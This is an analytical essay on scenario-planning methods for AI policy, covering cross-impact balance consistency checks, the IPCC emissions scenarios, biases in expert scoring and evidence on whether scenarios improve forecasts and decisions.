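An analyst who publishes only consistent scenarios would give this government just one, in which countries have already reached an agreement. That scenario would not describe a government without an agreement, which might have strict rules this year and loose ones in three years. The analyst would have rejected scenarios of both situations as inconsistent.

Removing the unstable scenarios also removes most of the conflict. In the two-driver example, companies that want to race and voters who want safety pull the country back and forth between loose and strict rules. In the one consistent scenario, low pressure still favours loose rules, but the agreement outweighs it, so the rules stay strict. Similarly, a strict filter might well reject every phase in an account of OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the company paused training, restarted and paused again, because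 each phase weakened the conditions that had produced it.

One possible fix is to add a middle level to each driver, so that pressure can also be medium and rules can also be moderate. Suppose medium pressure gives every kind of rule a score of 0, moderate rules give every level of pressure 0, and the extremes give the middle levels 0. Of the nine combinations, only medium pressure with moderate rules is then consistent, and it passes because all its scores are tied at 0.

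According to the experts' judgements, a country that starts from any combination other than the one the filter returns will never reach it, and will swing between extremes instead. If pressure is high and the rules are moderate, for example, high pressure favours strict rules and the old cycle begins. The filter's result is therefore not good news about compromise.

Consistency is still useful to know about. A finance ministry planning pensions for 2060 might reasonably care more about conditions that can last than about those that will pass in two years. The passing conditions may matter more to a ministry that has to decide next spring whether to loosen the rules.

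### Reporting cycles and near misses

Defenders of cross-impact balance can reply that this is a fault in how analysts report their results. Weimer-Jehle's procedure does find cycles. The analyst starts from some combination, changes the states that fail the consistency test, tests the new combination and repeats. Because the number of combinations is finite, the process must end in either a consistent scenario or a cycle. An analyst could present the cycle as a scenario, such as "twenty years of alternating crackdowns and relaxations", and describe what causes each change.

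*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) uses a morphological analysis with consistency checks to develop ten scenarios of how human technology might look in a thousand years. The scenarios are meant to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. One of them alternates between growth and collapse, but the paper deliberately leaves out societies on the verge of a turning point. That makes sense for astronomers, who are more likely to observe a long period than a short one, but people planning for AI may be living in the short period before a turning point.

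Cycles are harder to report than consistent scenarios because they can depend on the order in which things change. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for deciding what changes when, which always give the same consistent scenarios but not always the same cycles. In the example with an agreement, if all failing states change at once and tied states stay as they are, every starting point leads to the agreement within five steps. But if only one driver changes at a time, and pressure and national rules change before an international agreement can, a country without an agreement repeats the old cycle forever. It passes through a year of low pressure and strict rules, when an agreement would be easiest to reach, but politicians loosen the rules before diplomats can finish the agreement.

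The scores are identical in both cases. Under the first rule, a government could wait for the agreement, while under the second it would have to keep its regulations in place long enough for negotiations to succeed. The second rule seems more realistic because parliaments can usually change a law faster than many countries can agree on a treaty. But the matrix contains no information about speed, so an analyst has to add it.

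Scenarios that narrowly fail the check are easier to include. If the government accepts an inconsistency of up to 2, it gets three scenarios instead of one. The two additions are low pressure with an agreement but loose rules, and high pressure with strict rules but no agreement. The second at least includes an ongoing race. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and this one would still exclude high pressure with loose rules and no agreement, which many people would consider the most obvious danger.

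*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes another approach, which runs many random simulations from 2025 to 2050, each producing a linked sequence of scenarios. This is partly to test whether consistent scenarios survive when the world departs from the experts' judgements. Unlike a list of consistent scenarios, a simulation can show a country spending ten years in an unstable state before settling down.

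### Testing the IPCC's scenarios

The best-known test of existing scenarios with this method comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of greenhouse gas emissions scenarios that climate scientists used for years as inputs to their models.

*Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) describes how the IPCC's writers built four storylines from two axes. One axis ran from a globalised world to a world of separate regions, and the other from conventional economic development to sustainable development. The writers then added population, economic growth, energy use and other details to fit each storyline. In the regional, conventional world, called A2, the retreat from globalisation slows economic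 growth, slow growth leads to a large population, and people go on burning cheap fossil fuels. The IPCC divided the global, conventional world, A1, into three groups according to whether its energy came mainly from fossil fuels (A1FI), mainly from other sources (A1T) or from a balance of both (A1B).

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, treated each of the IPCC's four storylines as a combination of assumptions about separate drivers and used cross-impact balance to score its consistency. They also used a computer to construct and rank a very large number of other combinations. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and futures with highly carbon-intensive development were underrepresented in the IPCC's set.

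Vanessa Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008–2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes an earlier version of the test, which she did for her doctorate. Some carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and remained so when she changed the judgements. The A1T scenarios, which had the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems.

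Schweizer concluded that the IPCC's scenarios were not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term trends, although the IPCC had presented them as equally plausible. The qualification about long-term trends matters because she describes the less consistent scenarios as "unstable, or transition, scenarios", and a move away from fossil fuels is a transition. A world halfway through that move, with old power stations still running and new policies working against them, may well score badly for consistency, but a climate minister would be wrong to ignore it for that reason.

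The test is more convincing as a way to find missing scenarios. The IPCC had chosen two axes and filled in the rest by discussion, and it overlooked additional carbon-intensive futures that a computer found by going through the combinations. Schweizer adds that her result anticipated the discovery that actual emissions were following the highest rates the IPCC had considered. This is weak support, because the studies she cites appeared between 2006 and 2008 and she finished her doctorate in 2010. Anyone scoring the influences by then could have known about the trend.

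Researchers later used the method while the IPCC's successor scenarios were being prepared. They surveyed 25 experts to choose 13 factors, used 19 expert consultations to score the influences, ranked about 1.5 million combinations by consistency, and worked with the top 1,000. Ranking is less strict than a pass-or-fail test because researchers can still examine combinations just below the cut-off.

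### How far the scores rest on opinion

A computer can check millions of combinations, but people still supply the scores. In the example with three drivers, the agreement's effect on strict rules has a score of +3. An expert might think this is too high, because countries often sign agreements and then do little about them. The table shows the effect of changing only this score and the matching negative score for loose rules.

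| Score that the agreement gives to strict rules | Consistent scenarios |
|---|---|
| +3 | Low pressure, strict rules, agreement |
| +2 | The same, and also low pressure, loose rules, agreement |
| +1 | Low pressure, loose rules, agreement |

Whether an expert chooses "strongly promotes" (+3) or "weakly promotes" (+1) determines whether the government's only scenario has strict or loose rules. If one expert chooses each, averaging their scores to +2 happens to keep both scenarios, while a majority vote would drop one.

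*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' reports on using the method. One difficulty it mentions is that a group's consensus may be only a majority vote, or may reflect who has power in the room. It suggests that analysts may need to build a separate matrix for each conflicting worldview. This seems right for AI. An economist who trusts competition and a lawyer who trusts regulation could each fill in a matrix, and readers would see which scenarios are consistent under both.

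The review also repeats a warning from Eric Kemp-Benedict, a scenario researcher, that the worldviews of the people filling in the table influence the results and that the formal procedure hides this. A minister who hears that software has found the only consistent future may not ask who chose the numbers. But in *Telling better stories* (2012), his comment on the IPCC test, Kemp-Benedict expected the method to be useful for the next set of climate scenarios, especially combined with techniques that make scenarios diverse.

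Lloyd and Schweizer make the strongest case in its favour. When a group writes a story together, its assumptions usually remain unstated, so nobody else can reproduce the result. They argue that asking experts independently and recording each judgement is more objective, at least for scientific assessments like the IPCC's. (Schweizer is also a co-author of the IPCC test, so this is partly a defence of her own work.)

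The first example shows that written scores make a disagreement much easier to find than a well-written story does. A reader may doubt that low pressure leads politicians to loosen the rules, since laws often stay in force long after people forget why they passed them. She can change that influence from 2 to 0 and test the combinations again. Low pressure with strict rules then becomes consistent, and the cycle ends without an international agreement. The reader and the experts now know that they disagree about whether politicians repeal laws in quiet times, and they can look at what happened to earlier laws on banks or chemicals.

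Some differences in how experts score are harmless. Doubling every score in the matrix, or all the influences on one driver, leaves the results the same because only the relative sizes matter. But doubling all the influences that one driver has on the others can change the results. Suppose a diplomat scores all the effects of an agreement, a lawyer scores all the effects of rules, and the diplomat habitually uses bigger numbers. The agreement will then seem more powerful than if one person had scored both. It is therefore safer to have each expert score all the influences on a single driver.

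AI systems may also supply the scores. As its title suggests, *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* uses simulated experts in place of a human panel. This could save a lot of time and let an analyst repeat the exercise with many different panels. But if the same model simulates every expert, their agreement is weak evidence. A model trained on published opinion may also repeat the majority view.

### What a matrix for AI would require

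Researchers have used cross-impact balance mostly for energy, climate and the environment, but it would also suit the British scenarios of 2026. These have six drivers with five levels each. Each driver can influence the other five, so there are 30 directed pairs with 25 scores each, or 750 scores in total. At a minute per score, experts would need twelve and a half hours, after which a computer could test all 15,625 profiles for consistency. In practice the scoring would take longer, because the experts should also write down their reasons.

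The computer could check whether GO-Science's five scenarios sustain themselves under those scores and whether a more consistent one is missing, but it could not detect a missing driver. In the hospital that has excellent AI but hardly uses it, liability law and insurance hold adoption back. If neither is in the matrix, nothing opposes the push from high capability to high adoption, and the computer would probably reject the hospital's situation as inconsistent. Adding drivers quickly increases the number of scores needed. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues give 10 to 20 drivers as typical, and twelve drivers with five levels each would require 3,300 scores.

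Another difficulty is that the method adds up influences between pairs of drivers. In the example, strict rules always reduce competitive pressure, but in reality this may depend on whether other countries have similar rules. Every company slows down if they do. Otherwise, domestic companies may feel more pressure than before, because foreign rivals are catching up. Weimer-Jehle proves that a matrix can represent such cases with additional drivers, such as one that records whether strict rules and an agreement exist together. But someone has to notice that the driver is needed, which takes considerable experience, according to the 2020 review.

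The scores would also be less reliable for AI than for energy. Energy researchers have decades of records showing how fuel prices affect demand. Nobody has yet observed how AI that can do a month of office work unsupervised affects cooperation between countries. An expert might compare it with nuclear weapons, where the danger eventually led to treaties, or with industrial machinery, where countries mostly competed. The first comparison suggests that high capability promotes cooperation, and the second suggests that it hinders cooperation, so two careful panels could enter opposite signs in the same cell.

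## Do scenarios improve judgement?

Consistency checks assess the scenarios themselves, but a ministry also needs to know whether using them improves its officials' judgement. Officials could give more accurate probabilities, consider more of what might happen, or make better decisions, and they could improve in one of these ways without the others. An official who reads a story about a blockade of chip exports might raise her estimate of its probability from 3% to 15%, which may be much too high, and still make a good decision by finding a second supplier.

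There is little evidence on whether scenarios improve judgement, although the method is popular. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, cite a survey in which 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, reported using scenario planning by 1981. They found only three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, also treat such experiments as rare exceptions in a field that keeps producing new theories and typologies.

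### Why a detailed story seems likely

Adding a detail to a story can make it seem more probable, even though it can't raise the story's probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

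They found the same error in forecasts. In 1982 they asked people to estimate the probability of certain events in 1983. Some people judged an outcome alone, while others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the average answers (geometric means).

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |
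| 115 people at a forecasting congress | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| The same congress | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

Most people in the congress group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work, but mentioning an invasion of Poland still more than tripled their estimate.

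Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely both events are together. The first probability is much higher and raises their estimate of the second. Another of their experiments supports the idea that causal links matter. When they asked whether a man chosen at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of students wrongly chose the second. When the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a different, unrelated man being over 55, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Scenario writers explain how one event leads to the next so that readers can check the reasoning, but these explanations can also make the whole story seem likelier than it is.

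Tversky and Kahneman also tested students with a betting game. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another with an extra colour at the front, so it could never come up without the shorter one. Of the students who played for real money, 65% still chose the longer sequence. Some psychologists object that people may take "probable" to mean something like "believable", which could account for some of the answers about Linda, but the betting game didn't use the word.

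Nobody at the congress judged both versions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. Reading about Poland may have made some forecasters realise that an invasion was a serious possibility, while people in the other group never thought of it. Either the other group overlooked the possibility or those who read about Poland exaggerated it, and we can't tell which from the experiment. A scenario can therefore correct an oversight or make an event seem more likely than it is, and the reader may not notice which has happened.

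The longer a scenario is, the more readers can overestimate its probability. *Fenced Frontier*, with five steps at 80% each, had a chance of about 33%. With ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing may still easily believe the whole story.

People also tend to underestimate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose an AI company relies on ten independent safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing this year, and any one failure would let thieves copy its best model. A story about any particular failure would seem far-fetched, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

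Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasting, reported a related problem among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When they broke broad outcomes into specific scenarios and judged each one, their probabilities rose, and the totals could exceed 100%. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance that unemployment will rise sharply by 2030. She then considers three separate ways it could happen and gives 20% to automation, 15% to an investment crash and 10% to lost exports, which makes 45%. The higher figure may be better, since she may have overlooked the crash the first time. But if she does the same for steady and falling unemployment,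 and the totals for the three outcomes add up to 140%, at least one total is too high. Dividing each total by 1.4 would make them add up to 100% and lower the first to about 32%, but it would not necessarily make them accurate.

### A test with scored forecasts

The closest thing to a test of accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to training in scenarios, training in probability or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course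 taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, and to average estimates from several sources.

The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The researchers graded these forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows the average scores of people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

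| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Over the whole first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate than either group. The gains were small. On a question with two possible answers, a score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the right answer a 53% chance, and the better score of 0.41 to giving it 55%. Working in a team helped more than scenario training did. In the last week, untrained people scored 0.22 in teams and 0.31 alone. People in teams who had scenario training scored 0.24 that week, no better than those without it.

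This is good evidence that a short course in scenario thinking can improve forecasts a few months ahead. It doesn't show that reading a scenario helps, and the benefit may have come more from the course's warnings than from imagining futures. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2035. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability course and dropped the scenario one.

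### A wider view

Supporters of scenario planning claim that it counters overconfidence. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports an experiment in which business students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident.

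By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology students who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group, according to Phadnis and colleagues. The students forecast figures fifty years ahead, such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Nobody has good grounds for confidence about a murder rate in fifty years, so the added confidence looks harmful.

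Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so the wider ranges might have come from answering the same question twice. His students also knew more about the subjects they were forecasting than the psychology students did. If that familiarity made the difference, scenarios could help an experienced manager but mislead a newcomer. Few people have much experience of AI that can do a month of office work alone, so many officials may be more like the psychology students.

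Wider ranges are also not always better. Suppose a manager gives ten ranges and says that each has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. If only five of them do, she should widen them. If nine do, her ranges are about right, and widening them would only make her forecasts less useful. Researchers have to wait until the true figures are known to tell which is the case.

Scenarios may widen people's view through the same error that Tversky and Kahneman found. An official who has dismissed a chip blockade may take it seriously only after reading a vivid story about one. If her earlier estimate of the chance was far too low, a story that exaggerates it could bring her closer to the truth. Spaniol and Rowland note that Schoemaker's article dealt with both overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. However, there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel exactly. The scenario's author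 also decides which futures get a vivid story, and those without one may seem even less likely than before.

The method also affects what people see. *Roads Less Travelled* (2009), by Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz, compares four methods by applying them to the same material. Future Fabulators, a project of the group FoAM, quotes the article at length.

| Method | What the group does | What it tended to produce |
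|---|---|---|
| Two axes | Crosses two uncertainties | Four alternative outcomes for one issue, all on the same scale |
| Causal layered analysis | Looks beneath an issue for its social causes, then for the worldviews and myths behind them | Conversations about unspoken assumptions |
| Manoa | Traces how several emerging changes would spread and affect one another | A wide variety of detail at every level of a future |
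| Archetypes | Works from a fixed set of types of future | Outcomes for each worldview in the set |

An education ministry that used the four methods to think about AI tutors would probably have four different discussions. With two axes, it might compare cheap tutors with expensive ones. With causal layered analysis, it might ask why parents believe that a child needs a human teacher. Curry and Schultz concluded that no method was best for every purpose, and recommended combining them. They were practitioners reporting on their own exercise, and they judged the methods mainly by what participants discussed and experienced. They did not claim to show which method gives the most accurate picture of the future.

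In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) thinks that no tool can reliably predict AI's future, but that several can help people imagine more possibilities and discuss them in common terms. He favours workshops, scenarios and role-play, provided they are realistic, draw on data and bring several fields together. Fiction can narrow the view, he says, because writers have to entertain and often give AI a body, so readers picture robots and overlook software that reads job applications. His chapter surveys methods and doesn't include an experiment. He also notes that disagreement among experts can paralyse their listeners, so a wider view does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

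### Judging investments in ports and roads

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect people who make real decisions. They ran workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments meant to last thirty years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The participants included transport executives, company owners and government planners. A few days before the workshop, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. Each participant then read one of several scenarios, spent a morning discussing it in a group and judged how useful each investment would be in that future. In the afternoon, all the groups compared results. Participants answered the original questions again at the end of the morning and at the end of the afternoon.

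For the first two of the three studies, the table compares answers given before the workshop with answers given at the end of the day.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of judgements | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Confidence before | 46% "highly certain" | 0.811 on average |
| Confidence after | 46% "highly certain" | 0.814 on average |

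Many individuals changed their advice, their confidence or both, but the changes in confidence cancelled out. This agrees with neither of the student experiments.

The changes after the morning session were more systematic. Experts became more favourable to an investment if it did well in their scenario, and less favourable if it did badly. How far they moved depended on how confident they had been before. Being given a scenario was no evidence that it would happen, because the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation. Two port managers who started with the same views could end the session disagreeing about a new terminal that has to last until the 2040s, because one was given a world of booming trade and the other a world where factories move back home. They may still have learned something useful, such as what a terminal needs to pay for itself.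 But reading only one AI scenario, or only the fast ones, may shift people's judgement in the same way.

After using several scenarios, experts also favoured flexible options more. For example, a port might buy the land for a terminal now and decide later whether to build. Flexibility is often sensible when the future is uncertain, but it costs money, and nobody will know for decades whether these options were worth it.

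The studies had no control group because the agencies wanted every expert to take part fully. People who answer the same questionnaire twice in a week will change some answers anyway, and the experts had also spent a day arguing with colleagues. The changes in the table therefore can't all be attributed to the scenarios.

Meissner and Wulf (2013) found clearer signs of better decisions, though again with students. Phadnis and colleagues report that using scenarios in that study reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. A minister shows this bias if she approves a plan that "keeps 700 of 1,000 clerks in work" but rejects one that "cuts 300 of 1,000 clerks' jobs". Reducing the bias is an improvement because the two plans are the same. The students also rated their decisions more highly, but this is weaker evidence because people who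 have worked hard on a decision tend to think well of it.

Evidence from companies is weaker still. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but point out that stronger companies may be more likely to practise it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* retells a striking anecdote about a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence on it, so the credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. People retell this story because Enron failed, and a magazine would probably not have covered an institution that spent as much to protect itself from a sponsor that stayed healthy.

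### What remains a year later

Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, looked for lasting benefits and found little confirmation of them. They cite a 2015 review by Oteros-Rozas and colleagues of 23 projects from 2003 to 2014 in which researchers involved local people in building scenarios. Only two of the projects had evidence of effects more than a year after they ended.

The other 21 may still have achieved something. A farmer may plant different crops because of a workshop without telling anyone, and project teams often lack the money to return to check. Cairns and Wright say that answering the question properly would require reviewing many projects ten years or more after they ended.

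They suspect that power is part of the problem. The people who build a scenario often cannot carry out their plans, and those who can may support a plan in public but work against it in private. Suppose nurses use AI scenarios to plan how software could take over their paperwork so that they have more time with patients. Their plan may be excellent, but patients gain nothing if the hospital's finance director uses the saved hours to cut posts. A study of the nurses' judgement would still record a success, because it would not measure what happened on the wards.

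Even a famous exercise like the Mont Fleur scenarios is hard to judge. Spaniol and Rowland report that academics and practitioners have celebrated it for helping South Africans negotiate a peaceful transition. Cairns and Wright question its long-term benefits, citing the country's declining place in a corruption index and its rank of 105th out of 156 in a happiness report. Neither the peaceful transition nor these rankings are good evidence of what four stories from 1991 achieved, since so much else affected the country.

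### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Some scenario writers, including GO-Science, leave out likelihoods. They can argue that officials would otherwise prepare only for the most likely scenario, and so gain little from having several. A probability can also look like a measurement when it is a guess.

When scenarios come without probabilities, officials may treat them all as equally likely. Or they may judge each scenario's likelihood by how vivid and well explained it is, which Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest is a poor guide.

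Suppose rapid automation has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the government £40 billion, while a slowdown in AI has a 60% chance and would cost it £1 billion. The expected loss, which is the cost multiplied by its probability, is £2 billion for rapid automation and £0.6 billion for the slowdown. Officials who ignore rapid automation because it is unlikely would overlook the larger expected loss. If they instead treated the two scenarios as equally likely, they would judge the expected loss from automation to be 40 times that from the slowdown, when it is about three times as large.

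Rough probabilities therefore seem better than none, so long as officials consider them together with the costs. They should apply to a class of futures, such as all those with fast progress and international rivalry, rather than to one detailed story such as *Fenced Frontier*. If the classes cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100%, which guards against the inflation that Tetlock found. GO-Science's five scenarios don't cover every possibility, so anyone who assigns probabilities to them needs a sixth category for everything else, which might well be the most probable.

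The order of the exercise also matters. A ministry could ask its officials what they would do in each scenario, and only then show them any probabilities. That way, they would have a plan for the unlikely scenario before they were tempted to drop it.

### Advice for planning around AI

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios, rather than planning around a single date. They say governments should prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and difficult, especially where little preparation exists. Defence planners already prepare this way for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

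Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment contain real information about the near future, but that most forecasts don't help people choose what to do. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know how to respond. She would learn more from conditional forecasts, which might say (with invented figures) that the chance would fall to 12% with an international agreement but only to 19% with stricter reporting rules. Such forecasts connect scenarios with decisions, but forecasters can score only the ones whose conditions come true. If countries sign the agreement instead of tightening the reporting rules, nobody can check the 19% forecast.

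They also advise governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change their plans. Such triggers could include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Security officials need triggers based on what AI systems can do, because a dangerous system can cause harm before many people use it, while employment officials can wait for evidence from the labour market, such as job losses.

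Agreeing on a trigger is easier than measuring whether it has been met. One company might count research as automated when an AI system plans and runs an experiment under supervision, while another might count only work that no person checked. The companies also hold most of the data. Sarma and colleagues want them to adopt standard measures, but acknowledge that each may be reluctant to share its figures when its competitors don't. Their recommendations are sensible, but they rest on a broad, non-systematic review rather than a trial comparing planners who followed them with planners who didn't.

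The review mentions exercises from 2024 in which participants acted as policymakers facing advanced AI. Their recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. This suggests that the assumptions in an AI scenario can change what people recommend, but it doesn't suggest that people make better choices as a result.

The experiments on using scenarios also do not show that people who read or discussed scenarios went on to make more accurate forecasts. Schoemaker measured confidence, as did Kuhn and Sniezek. Meissner and Wulf measured framing effects and students' opinions of their own decisions, and Phadnis and colleagues measured experts' recommendations. The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* against the events of 2025, but this does not test whether reading the scenario improved other people's forecasts.

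Researchers could test whether scenarios improve judgement fairly cheaply by randomly assigning several hundred officials to read *AI 2027*, GO-Science's *Slow Burn*, both or neither. The officials would then forecast twenty events due within a year and choose how to spend an imaginary budget. If they behave like the transport experts, those who read only one scenario will shift their answers towards it, which would show only that the story was persuasive. The useful comparison is between those who read both and those who read neither. If the first group forecast more accurately, the scenarios would have improved their judgement, at least about the coming year.
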